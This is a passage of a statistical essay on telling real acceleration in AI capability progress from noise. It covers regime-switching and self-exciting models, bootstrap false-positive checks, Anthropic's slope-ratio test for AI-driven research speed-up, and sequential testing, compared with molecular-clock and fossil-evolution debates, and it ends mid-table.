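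A regime-switching model, or hidden Markov model, lets the pace itself change. In a simple version,

gain in month t = average gain in the current state + noise,

where the state is either slow or fast, and the chance of switching next month depends only on the current state. Analysts cannot observe the state directly and have to infer it from the gains. Biologists use models of the same kind to divide DNA sequences into regions.

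Suppose the slow state in this example averages 8 points a year, the fast state averages 15, and both are equally likely at first. If the monthly noise has an SD of 1.5 points, a gain of 2 points in one month raises the probability of the fast state only from 50% to 57%. With an SD of 0.5, the same gain raises it to 92%. When the noise is large, an analyst needs many months of data to recognise a change of state.

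If the acceleration of 2024 was a lasting break, the kind a break test looks for, the faster pace will continue, whereas in a regime-switching model the slow state is expected to return. If the chance of switching is 2% a month in either state, the average stay is 50 months. Two years after the index is known to be in the fast state, there is a 69% chance that it is in that state, and the expected pace is 12.8 points a year instead of 15.

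The chance of switching between regimes is hard to estimate. With one switch in 48 months, the 95% confidence interval for the monthly chance runs from about 0.05% to 12%, so the average stay in one regime could be anywhere from nine months to more than 150 years. Fitting a regime-switching model requires data in which regimes recur, and the ECI's history contains at most one clear change of pace.

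Casini and Perron point out that a break test that allows only one change may miss a fast period that starts and ends within the data, because the pace is the same before and after it. They recommend first testing for any number of breaks up to a maximum. Haldrup and colleagues add that a stationary process that switches between states can produce departures so persistent that a short series looks like a random walk.

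The same model can describe release dates if each state has its own release rate. GPT-4's year at the top of the ECI would then be a slow state, and the records since Claude 3 Opus would belong to a fast one. But a single long wait is not enough evidence of a slow state that could recur.

### Releases that trigger releases

In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the chance of another. The rate of events at time t is

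λ(t) = μ + Σ r × ω × e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum covers all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The background rate μ produces events that nothing triggered. Each event directly triggers r others on average, with an average delay of 1/ω. Those can trigger more in turn, so each background event starts a cluster of 1/(1 − r) events on average, provided that r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the average cluster has two events.

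One AI release could trigger another if a company brings a launch forward to answer a rival, or if developers quickly build on someone else's published method. Either would make releases cluster, as a Hawkes process predicts. But apart from GPT-4's long lead, the ECI records are more evenly spaced than independent events would be. Counting OpenAI's same-day releases separately may make the second release in each pair look like a response to the first.

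### Telling triggering from a hidden change of rate

Suppose that releases follow one of two rules:

- **Hidden rate:** the rate switches between one and three releases a month, and stays at each level for six months on average.
- **Triggering:** one release a month occurs on its own, and each release directly triggers half a release on average, with an average delay of a month and a half.

| | Hidden rate | Triggering |
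|---|---|---|
| Average releases a month | 2 | 2 |
| Index of dispersion, 3-month windows | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Index of dispersion, 12-month windows | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Index of dispersion, very long windows | 4 | 4 |

The match is exact for windows of every length, and the two processes also have the same correlation between the numbers of releases in any two periods. A test based only on averages, variances and correlations therefore could not distinguish them, even with unlimited data.

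A full likelihood comparison, which uses the exact dates, can do better. The hidden rate, for example, never exceeds three releases a month, while triggering has no such limit and occasionally produces a much larger cluster. But the differences are small. A rough calculation that treats all the parameters as known suggests it would take about 600 releases, or 25 years of data at two releases a month, to favour the correct process by typical odds of 20 to 1. With 17 releases, the typical odds would be about 1.1 to 1. Stronger clustering would reduce the number needed, but having to estimate the parameters would increase it.

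The distinction matters for predicting what happens if a company cancels a launch. If releases trigger one another at these values, cancelling one would prevent one further release on average, counting indirect responses, but if a hidden rate drives them, it would prevent none. Evidence of when companies planned their launches, and why they moved them, would help distinguish the two explanations more than a few extra release dates would.

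### A self-exciting model of AI patents

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, fitted a model of this type to American patent publications in eight areas of AI from 2014 to 2023, together with an index of public interest based on Google searches. In their equation, a publication can raise the later rate of publication in its own area and in the other seven, and public interest can raise these rates too.

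They chose among versions of the model using data from 2022 and then forecast the number of publications in 2023. The typical error was 471, compared with 532 for a plain Hawkes model. But the 95% interval for the improvement runs from a loss of 61 to a gain of 167, so the extra structure may not help. Letting public interest affect the publication rate made the forecasts worse, and the selected version omits this effect.

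These forecasts are not evidence that one invention triggers another, because the self-exciting terms could be absorbing ordinary growth. AI patent volume rose sharply after 2020, but the selected model has constant background rates. Rafe and Das also looked for a change of regime in 2022, but the months of prominent AI events, including the launch of ChatGPT, did not stand out from placebo months.

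Patent dates are also poorly suited to measuring fast reactions. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, so an invention made in response to a published patent would usually appear much later. The patent result therefore provides little evidence about whether AI companies respond to each other's releases within weeks.

### Feedback in capability itself

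Progress could also feed on itself through capability, if better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, study this possibility with equations that contain no random shocks. In the simplest case,

growth rate = a × capability^p.

Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if p stays above 1, but not if p is 1 or less. The proposed estimate of p from data is the slope of the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of capability.

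The estimate depends on where the capability scale has its zero. In Epoch AI's fit, the ECI's pace rose by a factor of 1.85 between periods with typical scores of about 120 and 142, which gives p = 3.7. Subtracting 100 from every score leaves the gains unchanged but lowers p to 0.8, below the threshold. Jafari and colleagues fix the zero by convention, setting capability to 0 at a reference date. They leave random shocks and sudden jumps to future work, so their test cannot yet distinguish feedback from a random walk that happened to speed up.

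## Controlling false positives by simulation

Many of the thresholds in the previous sections come from theory about long, regular series, while AI histories are short, uneven and made up of record-setting results. An analyst can rely less on that theory by simulating thousands of histories with steady progress, running the same analysis on each, and counting how often it detects an acceleration. Statisticians call this a parametric bootstrap, because a fitted model generates the data. Epoch AI's bootstrap of the ECI instead resampled the real AI models, so its samples included the bend in the real data.

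### The parametric bootstrap

1. Fit the steady model to the real history. For the ECI, this means one straight line, the spread of models around it, and any correlation between one model's error and the next.
2. Generate an artificial history with the real release dates. Give each model a capability from the steady model, draw scores for it on the benchmarks that the real model took, re-estimate the index from those scores, and keep only the models that set records.
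3. Run the whole analysis on the artificial records, including the search for a breakpoint and any choice between curves, and note the test statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 N times. If r artificial histories have a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (r + 1)/(N + 1).
5. Repeat the simulation with an acceleration planted at a known date, such as a doubling of the slope. The share of histories in which the analysis reports it is the power.

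Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real history among the steady ones, so the p-value can't be zero. If the true p-value is 5%, the standard error of its estimate is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 artificial histories and 0.2 percentage points with 10,000.

The analyst has to analyze each simulated history in exactly the same way as the real one. Someone who searches the real ECI for a breakpoint but tests a single fixed date in each simulation will get a p-value of 0.7% instead of about 4%. The 4% also comes from a simplified null model, which adds independent, normally distributed noise to a line at the 17 record dates. A full version would simulate all 149 models and then find which ones set records.

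If a history has a real bend, a steady model fitted to it overestimates the noise, because the residuals include the bend. On the ECI records, the typical residual is 4.0 points around a single line and 3.3 around two joined lines. Overestimating the noise makes little difference to a test based on an F statistic, which divides by the estimated noise, but it reduces the power of a test based on the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. Noisier simulations produce more extreme ratios, so a real acceleration looks less unusual.

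### The Rosetta Stone simulations

Ho and colleagues did steps 2, 3 and 5 for their own detector, which compares the slopes of two joined lines. In the example settings in Appendix D, capability rises by 3.5 units between 2020 and 2030, or about 8 ECI points a year. They scatter 600 models at random over the decade, with noise of about one ECI point, and add 30 benchmarks that get harder at the same rate. They test each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and keep only scores between 5% and 95%. They give the detector these scores but not the capabilities behind them. In some runs, the pace of capability increases at a set date, such as the start of 2027.

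The delay of two to three months in detecting a doubling depended on the conditions.

| Change in conditions | Effect on the time to detection |
|---|---|
| Noise rises from half the baseline to four times the baseline | 4.1 times as long |
| All models speed up, instead of a quarter of them | 27% faster |
| The pace rises by a factor of 4 or 8, instead of 2 | Little difference |

The last result surprised Ho and colleagues, since an eightfold acceleration should be much easier to detect than a doubling. One possible reason is that the detector needs a few new records before it can fit a second slope, however steep that slope is.

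The false positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Ho and colleagues refer readers to Appendix D for a detailed analysis of false positives, but the appendix does not show which conditions produced the lowest and highest rates. Users of the detector would have to work this out from the public code. Epoch AI's summary of the research states that the detector can "reliably" detect a doubling within two to three months, but omits the false positives.

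The simulation is realistic in the number of scores per model, with an average of 7.5 (a quarter of 30 benchmarks) compared with 7.4 in the real dataset. Other conditions are more favourable than reality. The example has 60 models a year, while Epoch AI's history of the ECI has about 37. Real launches cluster, and evaluators tend to test new models on new benchmarks instead of a random selection. The printed formula for capability adds noise only before the acceleration. This may be a misprint, but if the code does the same, real accelerations would take longer to detect than the simulated ones.

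The noise may also not be normally distributed. One standard test on the residuals of the real data detected no departure from normality, but three others did. Ho and colleagues consider this a limitation, though not a critical one, because they study the trend at the frontier. But the frontier consists of the highest scores, so it depends more than an average does on how often extreme errors occur.

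### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently accelerated, and that the detector would notice a real acceleration 90% of the time. With a false positive rate of 38%, the probability of an acceleration after an alarm is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.38 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.484 = 37%.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities and false positive rates, always with a detection rate of 90%.

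| Probability before the alarm | False positive rate 5% | 14% | 38% | 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 25% | 11% | 8% |
| 20% | 82% | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

If the detector raises no alarm, the probability falls from 20% to about 4%. The absence of an alarm is therefore more informative than an alarm, provided that the detection rate really is 90%. Ho and colleagues report how long detection takes but not how often it succeeds. With their threshold of 2, the estimated ratio for a true doubling would be below the threshold about half the time at any single check, unless the estimates tend to be too high. If the detection rate is only 50%, an alarm raises the probability to 25% and the absence of one lowers it only to 17%.

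A second alarm a month later adds little evidence because it rests on nearly the same records as the first, and a lucky score that caused the first alarm would probably still be among them. If the two alarms were independent, they would raise the probability from 20% to 58%.

Whether a 37% chance of a real acceleration justifies action depends on how bad it would be to act on a false one. An investigation is worthwhile if missing a real acceleration would be at least 1.7 times as bad as investigating a false one. That condition is easy to meet if investigating only means asking a few researchers to look more closely, but halting a training run would require stronger evidence.

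### When the null model is too tidy

A simulation can only reveal problems that its null model includes. In the Rosetta Stone simulations, each AI model's error is independent of the others. Real errors probably aren't, because developers release several models built on the same base, and one unusual benchmark can raise or lower the scores of a whole generation.

Suppose an analyst fits one line to a long series in which each error carries over a fixed share of the previous one. The usual standard error formula then understates the slope's uncertainty.

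| Correlation between neighbouring errors | True standard error, relative to the usual formula | False positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 51% |

A parametric bootstrap with independent noise would reproduce the 5% in every row. Running it 10,000 times would make that figure more precise without correcting it. A random walk is the extreme case of dependent noise.

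One remedy is to estimate the correlation and build it into the simulated noise. Another is to resample runs of neighbouring observations, which preserves short-term correlation. Rafe and Das did this for the intervals around their patent forecasts, using blocks of three months. But their one-year test period held only four separate blocks, and an AI history with 17 records is nearly as limited. The estimated correlation is also very uncertain in such a short history, so it is sensible to run the simulation with several plausible correlations and report the whole range of p-values.

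A simulation that leaves out the selection of records can also understate the false positive rate. Suppose the average model improves steadily, and models released in the same quarter differ with an SD of 5 points. The best of 5 models is on average 1.16 SDs above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 SDs above it. If the number of releases per quarter grows from 5 to 20 over two years, the frontier rises by an extra 3.5 points, or about 1.8 points a year. A null model that adds noise to a straight line at the record dates never produces this effect, so the test may report it as an acceleration. That result would be correct for the best available model, which did improve faster, but a false alarm for the typical model, which improved at the same rate as before.

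Selecting only record-setting models can also create bends in the trend, even when the number of releases is constant. If a model sets a record partly through a lucky score, the frontier stays flat until other models catch up. A line fitted to the flat stretch is too shallow, so the line after it looks like an acceleration. GPT-4's year at the top could be an example, since its score is very uncertain. Simulations that generate scores for all the models and then select the records reproduce these flat stretches, which shows how often they cause false positives.

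### Placebo dates

An analyst can also check for false positives in the real series. If a break on the date of an event reflects that event, the same test should find weaker breaks on placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. The analyst doesn't have to specify the noise, because the real series already contains it.

Rafe and Das applied the method to the 12 months of 2022. For each month, they took the 12 months before and the 12 after, and compared one model for the whole window with separate models for the two halves. They did this for both the patent counts and the index of Google searches. A positive score meant the separate models did better. Four months contained a milestone, and the other eight were placebos.

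| Month in 2022 | Milestone | Score | Rank of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | None (placebo) | 0.358 | 1 |
| April | DALL-E 2 | 0.130 | 2 |
| October | White House AI Bill of Rights | −1.656 | 5 |
| August | Stable Diffusion | −3.130 | 9 |
| November | ChatGPT | −3.711 | 11 |

The ranks here follow the scores, so October is fifth, although the published table lists it tenth. With either ranking, a placebo month comes first and ChatGPT's month comes eleventh. The ranks of the four milestones add up to 27, while those of four months picked at random would add up to 26 on average. Only February and April have positive scores, so in the other ten months splitting the data made the predictions worse.

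This negative result is useful, but the design could hardly have produced a positive one. With 12 candidates, a given month has a 1/12 (8%) chance of ranking first at random, so even first place for ChatGPT would have missed the 5% level, which needs at least 20 candidates. The placebo comparisons also include real milestones. The year after the February split contains all four, including ChatGPT's launch. Neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 months, so the 12 scores are far from independent. Because the data are patents and searches, the result has little bearing on whether AI capability jumped.

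Rafe and Das also measured how much the estimated link between patents and searches shifted at each split. The shift was largest around ChatGPT's launch, but they did not include it in the score. An analyst who switched to this measure after seeing the main result would be searching again, this time over statistics instead of dates.

The ECI also allows a small placebo test. The first reasoning models raised the record by 6.6 points in September 2024, the largest of the 18 gains between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. If the size of a gain were unrelated to its date, this gain would have a 1 in 18 chance, or about 6%, of being the largest. The second-largest gain, 6.1 points, came from the next reasoning model, o1. This is suggestive, but analysts already knew these gains were large when they began to treat reasoning models as a separate group.

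### Anthropic's slope ratio

Since April 2026, Anthropic has used a test of this type to help decide how dangerous its models are. It introduced the test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on that model's safety tests. The company wanted to know whether AI was already speeding up its own research. It built its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It kept only the Anthropic models that advanced the frontier, fitted two lines to their scores, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

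Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three frontier models before Mythos Preview and reported ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which summarises the method, lists the slopes for each breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Models after it | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
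| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 depends on a single score about two months after the breakpoint. If that score were 4 points too high, the true later slope would be 24 points a year lower and the ratio would be about 2.8. Anthropic's 95% intervals for later models extend about 4 points in each direction, so an error of that size is plausible. Anthropic says the error bars for Mythos Preview are quite large because few of its benchmarks were hard enough for the model.

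The intervals may also be too narrow. Anthropic computed them from 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two refits share most of their data, as do the resamples used to date METR's breakpoint. The same correction would make the intervals about twice as wide.

A rough calculation shows how often such a test might raise a false alarm. Anthropic fitted a line to eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview lay 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of trend. These figures come from the later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about Mythos Preview. After two months, a model needs to be only 2.3 points above the line for the slope ratio at the last breakpoint to reach 2.

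If the noise in each score has an SD of 2 points, as Anthropic's intervals suggest, the gap between a new model's score and the extended trend line has an SD of about 2.5 points. About 18% of histories with steady progress would then give a slope ratio of 2 or more at this breakpoint, but only about 1% would give a gap of 5.8 points or more. That 1% rises to about 9% if the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score is twice as large. Mythos Preview was therefore probably above the old trend, but a slope ratio of 2 on its own would have been weak evidence.

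Anthropic checked the bend by removing groups of benchmarks and models. Its size varied a good deal, but its direction stayed the same. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. It also refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This treats earlier releases as placebo dates. But with eight earlier models, the p-value could be no lower than 1/9, or 11%, even if Mythos Preview showed the largest bend of the nine, and the card gives no results for the earlier models.

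A bend would not show that AI caused it, and Anthropic gives four reasons to think that AI did not:

- The researchers responsible for the advances said in interviews that they had little help from AI. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, so it cannot measure what Mythos Preview itself contributes to research.
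- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic thinks a doubling of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

The third reason can be quantified. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' productivity, and doubling progress takes a 40-fold uplift in productivity, then a fourfold uplift speeds progress up by about 30%. That would be too small to see in the slope of a handful of scores.

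### Testing for a sustained doubling

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that can automate research. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. In its later system cards, Anthropic treats the second condition as a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, where it can attribute the doubling to AI.

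In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not meet this condition. The model scored about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had, and Anthropic inferred that progress was continuing at a roughly constant rate. In July, Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Claude Opus 5, which scored 162.1, compared with 161.3 for Mythos 5. In both cases it also cited internal measures of how much AI was accelerating its research, few of which it has published.

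A constant distance above the old line is what a level jump would produce. The word "sustained" is therefore important, because a level jump first looks like a steeper slope. If a jump of J points interrupts a trend of b points a year, and t years have passed since the breakpoint, the average pace since then exceeds the old pace by a factor of

1 + J / (b × t).

With J = 5.8 and b = 13.6, the factor is 3.6 after two months, 2 after five months and 1.4 after a year. A one-off jump therefore looks like at least a doubling of the pace until enough time has passed for the old pace to produce a gain of the same size.

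The June and July scores came too soon to distinguish the two patterns. If the pace had permanently doubled in April, Mythos 5 would have been only about 2.3 points further above the old line than Mythos Preview, and a model in late July about 4 points further. Both differences are within the error bars. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled relies partly on the same index, so it shares this weakness.

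The rules for counting a model also leave room for judgement. In April, Anthropic left out models that did not raise the frontier. Opus 5 had the highest score the company had measured, but Anthropic counted it as a non-frontier model because its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. This left the slope ratio unchanged. Including Opus 5 would have reduced the later slope, since it gained only 0.8 points in about six weeks, so leaving it out did not hide an acceleration. But deciding whether to count a model after seeing its score could hide one in future. Anthropic also re-estimates the whole index when it adds models, which shifts earlier scores slightly.

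### Repeated looks

Anthropic compared five models with this trend between April and July 2026. Each comparison could produce a false alarm by chance. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly this risk grows when a researcher repeatedly tests accumulating data at the 5% level. The table compares their results with those for tests on fresh data.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm, accumulating data | Chance of a false alarm, fresh data each time |
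|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |

When a test is repeated as data accumulate, the risk of a false positive grows more slowly than it would with independent tests, because successive tests share most of their observations. But someone who keeps testing will eventually get a false positive. Trying three breakpoints each time raises the risk further.

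Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a drug trial's results before it ends. For five planned looks, Pocock's method keeps the overall false positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below 1.6% at each look. O'Brien and Fleming's method starts with a far stricter threshold and loosens it at each look, reaching about 4% at the fifth. Both methods are better suited to a trial with a known end than to AI monitoring, which continues indefinitely.

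A likelihood ratio can remain valid however long the monitoring lasts. After each new score, the analyst multiplies the running ratio by

probability of the new gain if the pace has doubled / probability of the new gain if progress is steady.

If progress is steady, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the analyst checks. However, waiting for the ratio to reach 20 delays the detection of a real change. Suppose the steady pace is 15 points a year and monthly gains are independent with an SD of 1.5 points. If the pace doubles, the logarithm of the ratio grows by 0.35 a month on average, so it takes about nine months to reach ln 20 = 3.0. With an SD of 0.5 points, it takes only a month or two. A promise to detect a doubling within two to three months is therefore credible only if the noise is small or the analyst accepts many false alarms.

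If progress has been steady for years, the ratio will be far below 1 and will take a long time to recover. The cumulative sum method, which Page proposed in 1954, solves this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, but with a threshold of 20 and monthly checks, they are at least 20 months apart on average.

Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing from sequential testing to reduce their false positives. The parametric bootstrap can also help. The analyst simulates histories of steady progress one release at a time, runs the test after every release, and notes the largest value the statistic reaches in each history. A threshold that only 5% of simulated histories ever exceed then accounts for the repeated testing, the choice of breakpoints and the selection of records together. The threshold has to cover a fixed period, such as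 the next two years, and the analyst has to decide beforehand which models will count.

All these methods assume that a model's score does not affect when the analyst sees it. But developers know a model's score before they release it, and may hold back a disappointing model until further training lifts its score above the record. The public history then contains longer waits and fewer small gains than the underlying progress would produce. A simulation that keeps the real release dates but draws new scores at random removes this link between dates and scores, so its false positive rate may not apply when developers choose release dates based on scores.

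## Molecular clocks, punctuated equilibrium and where the comparison with AI fails

Analysts can use simulations to estimate how often a test raises false alarms under a null model, but they still have to choose the model. Evolutionary biologists have argued about the same choice since the 1960s, first over changes in proteins and later over changes in fossils. Two papers from 2026 apply ideas from those debates to AI. Biologists could partly justify the assumptions behind these ideas for genes, but most of those assumptions do not hold for AI.

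### Why genes might keep time

A substitution occurs when a mutation replaces the earlier version of a gene throughout a population. In the 1960s, Zuckerkandl and Pauling found that substitutions in proteins often occur regularly enough to serve as a "molecular clock", as *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed* recounts. Kimura then offered a theoretical explanation, arguing that most substitutions are neutral, meaning they neither help nor harm the organism.

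Suppose that a population has N members with one copy of each gene, and that each birth brings a neutral mutation with probability u. About N × u new mutations then appear in each generation. Each starts as one copy among N, so its chance of eventually taking over is 1/N. The rate of substitution per generation is

N × u × 1/N = u.

A larger population produces more mutations, but each is less likely to spread, and the two effects cancel. With u = 0.001, a population of a thousand and a population of a million both average one substitution per thousand generations.

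If substitutions are also independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. *A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for the molecular clock* implies that the index of dispersion across lineages that have evolved for the same length of time should then be 1. AI has only one history, so we could compute the index for AI releases only across windows of time.

### More variation than the clock allows

Real proteins often fail this test because their index is well above 1, a pattern biologists call the overdispersed molecular clock (Wilke, 2004, *Molecular clock in neutral protein evolution*).

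In the 1980s, the geneticist John Gillespie took this as evidence of an "episodic clock", in which short bursts of substitutions separate long periods of slow change. Bursts of exactly three substitutions would give an index of 3, by the same arithmetic as for AI releases that come in pairs. Gillespie considered such bursts incompatible with neutral theory. He suggested that the clock had looked steady only because individual amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, change so rarely.

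Neutral evolution can also produce an index above 1. Wilke describes a proposal by Bastolla and coworkers that a protein sometimes drifts into a region where few further mutations are harmless, so substitutions become rare until it drifts out again.

A third possibility is that lineages differ permanently. Generation length and the efficiency of DNA repair both affect the rate, according to *The Genome as an Evolutionary Timepiece*. If c is the standard deviation of the lineages' rates divided by their mean, and m is the average number of substitutions, the index is

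I = 1 + c² × m.

With c = 0.3, the index is 1.9 after an average of 10 substitutions and 10 after an average of 100. Permanent differences therefore make the index grow without limit. If the differences are brief fluctuations, they average out and the index levels off. *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution* reports simulations of neutral evolution in 100 lineages in which the index levelled off, at about 1.2 in one example. With another simulation method, the index kept rising.

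Combining data from many proteins can also hide bursts of change in individual ones. *Frequent lineage-specific substitution rate changes support an episodic model for protein evolution* found that hundreds of proteins in humans and other apes departed from a constant rate. Some sped up and others slowed down, so the combined rate still looked constant. In the same way, an AI capability index can rise smoothly even when progress on individual benchmarks is uneven.

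Biologists now often use models called relaxed clocks, which let the rate of evolution vary between lineages. *Practical Guide and Review of Fossil Tip-Dating in Phylogenetics* describes a constant rate as almost never warranted, except perhaps among very close relatives. *The Evolution of Molecular Clocks* is more favourable to the constant-rate model, or strict clock, and describes it as statistically adequate for many datasets.

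But relaxed clocks also fail when bursts of change occur as species split. *Investigating the reliability of molecular estimates of evolutionary time* simulated such histories and dated them with standard software. The dates were wrong by an average of 20% with one program, and by 75% or 91% with another, depending on how it allowed rates to vary. *Strong mitochondrial DNA support for a Cretaceous origin of modern avian lineages* explains the direction of the error. If an analyst mistakes a burst for ordinary change, every earlier split looks too old. Fitting joined lines to the ECI can cause a similar error, making a jump in September 2024 look like a change of slope several months earlier.

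### When the composition of the sequence changes

Most models of DNA change also assume that the mix of bases is stationary, meaning that the proportions of A, C, G and T stay the same on average. If this is false, the pace of change can vary even when the rules governing it stay fixed.

Suppose that an A or T turns into a G or C at a rate of 0.1 per 100 million years, and that the reverse change has a rate of 0.3. The share of G and C then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25%. If f is the current share, the total rate per site is

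0.3 × f + 0.1 × (1 − f).

At the stable share of 25% G and C, the rate is 0.15 substitutions per site per 100 million years. A lineage that starts with 75% G and C has an initial rate of 0.25, which declines as its composition shifts. After 100 million years it has accumulated about 0.23 substitutions per site. An analyst who assumes the stable rate would estimate its age at 155 million years.

Changing composition can also make unrelated sequences look related. Two random sequences with equal shares of all four bases match at 25% of sites. If both have 80% G and C, they match at 34%, and if one has 80% and the other 20%, they match at only 16%. A model that assumes stationarity may therefore group species by composition instead of ancestry. Nonstationary models avoid this by letting composition change along the branches of the tree, but they have more parameters to estimate.

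Lewis's objection that changing benchmarks could have bent the ECI has the same structure.

### Stasis, random walks and direction in fossils

In 1972, the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium as an alternative to steady, gradual change. *Evolutionary Transition in the Late Neogene Planktonic Foraminiferal Genus Truncorotalia* summarises the theory's prediction that a species stays much the same for long periods and then changes so quickly that fossils seldom record the transition. These long periods of stasis are the core of the theory. The change is quick relative to geological time, and *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* notes that the rapid phase may last a few hundred thousand years.

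For decades, palaeontologists interpreted the same fossils in opposite ways. Hunt replaced verbal descriptions with three statistical models of how the average of a trait, such as shell size, changes over time.

| Model | Change from one sample to the next | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Directional change | Random steps with a non-zero average | Average step, variance of steps |
| Random walk | Random steps that average zero | Variance of steps |
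| Stasis | Independent scatter around a fixed value | Fixed value, variance of scatter |

Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, fitted the models to more than 250 series of fossil measurements. Hunt's lecture slides, *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, give the results for 251 series from 53 lineages: directional change fitted best in 5%, a random walk in 49% and stasis in 46%. According to *Evolutionary Mode in Fossil Sequences*, a conference abstract, even a small share of directional series is probably an overestimate, because investigators' choices favour such series.

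Change can have a consistent direction without being smooth. *Through Time and Across Traits* points out that a weak but persistent direction looks like noise over short intervals and like a trend over long ones. For example, a score that gains 15 points a year on average, with random monthly shocks that have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, would fall in about one month in five but in only about one year in 500.

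Hunt also fitted models with a sudden shift between two periods of stasis. One researcher had already cited a series of trilobites as an example of pulsed change, and another had cited the same series as an example of gradual change. For this series, the sudden-shift model received an Akaike weight of 0.505 and the random walk 0.375, so the statistics slightly favoured a pulse but did not resolve the dispute.

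Uneven gaps between fossil samples can create the appearance of a sudden jump. In *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, the time between neighbouring samples ranges from less than a thousand years to more than half a million, depending on how fast sediment built up. The typical change in a random walk grows with the square root of time, so it is more than 20 times as large across the longest gaps as across the shortest. The larger change looks like a jump if we assume the samples are equally spaced.

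### Denser sampling looks like more change

Biologists can measure change along a family tree only between points where they have a sequence or can reconstruct one. If a site changes from A to G and back to A between two such points, they see no change. They detect more of these hidden changes in lineages with more known branches. *Punctuational evolution is pervasive in distal site metastatic colonization* calls the resulting error the node-density artefact, which can create a false link between branching and evolutionary change.

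Suppose that each site undergoes one substitution on average and that every base is equally likely to turn into any of the other three. The start and end of the lineage then differ at 55% of sites. With four evenly spaced branching points in between, the differences over the five steps add up to 88%, so the same history appears to contain 60% more change.

Biologists correct for hidden substitutions, but *Inferring speciation modes in a clade of Iberian chafers* explains that estimates can still be too low in lineages with few intermediate branching points. The "delta" test looks for this error by fitting

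total change = β × (number of branching events)^(1/δ).

If each split really brings a burst of change, total change grows in proportion to the number of splits and δ is 1. The artefact makes measured change grow more slowly than the number of splits, so δ is above 1. With δ = 2, four times as many splits come with only twice as much measured change.

The total rise of an AI frontier does not have this problem because it depends only on the first and last scores, but the number and size of its jumps also depend on the models in between. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro, the ECI record rose by 5.07 points in three gains, the largest of which was 2.77 points. Without the two intermediate models, the history would show one jump of 5.07 points.

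### 125 architectures in 13 years

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 125 named AI architectures (designs such as the Transformer) that appeared between 2012 and 2024. The most appeared in 2021 (19) and 2017 (16). The coefficient of variation (SD/mean) of the yearly counts is 0.53, which is lower than the values for both early trilobites (0.79) and mammals after the dinosaurs (2.19). Spiro mistakenly places 0.53 between those two values and, for that reason, considers it consistent with punctuated equilibrium.

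The mean is 125/13 = 9.6 architectures a year. A Poisson process with that rate would have a coefficient of variation of about 1/√9.6 = 0.32 by chance alone. The index of dispersion is

I = (coefficient of variation)² × mean = 0.53² × 9.6 = 2.7.

If the rate were constant, 13 yearly counts would give an index this high only about 0.1% of the time. Spiro's data therefore rule out a constant rate, but they don't establish that there were bursts. Spiro also fits a logistic curve to the cumulative count, with a slow start, a fast middle and a ceiling of about 142 architectures. This smooth trend makes the yearly counts vary a great deal without any bursts.

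The text gives the curve's ceiling but not its steepness, so the table uses three curves that all reach 125 at the end of 2024.

| Architectures on the curve by the end of 2012 | Coefficient of variation without any random scatter | Index of dispersion with Poisson scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 3.7 |
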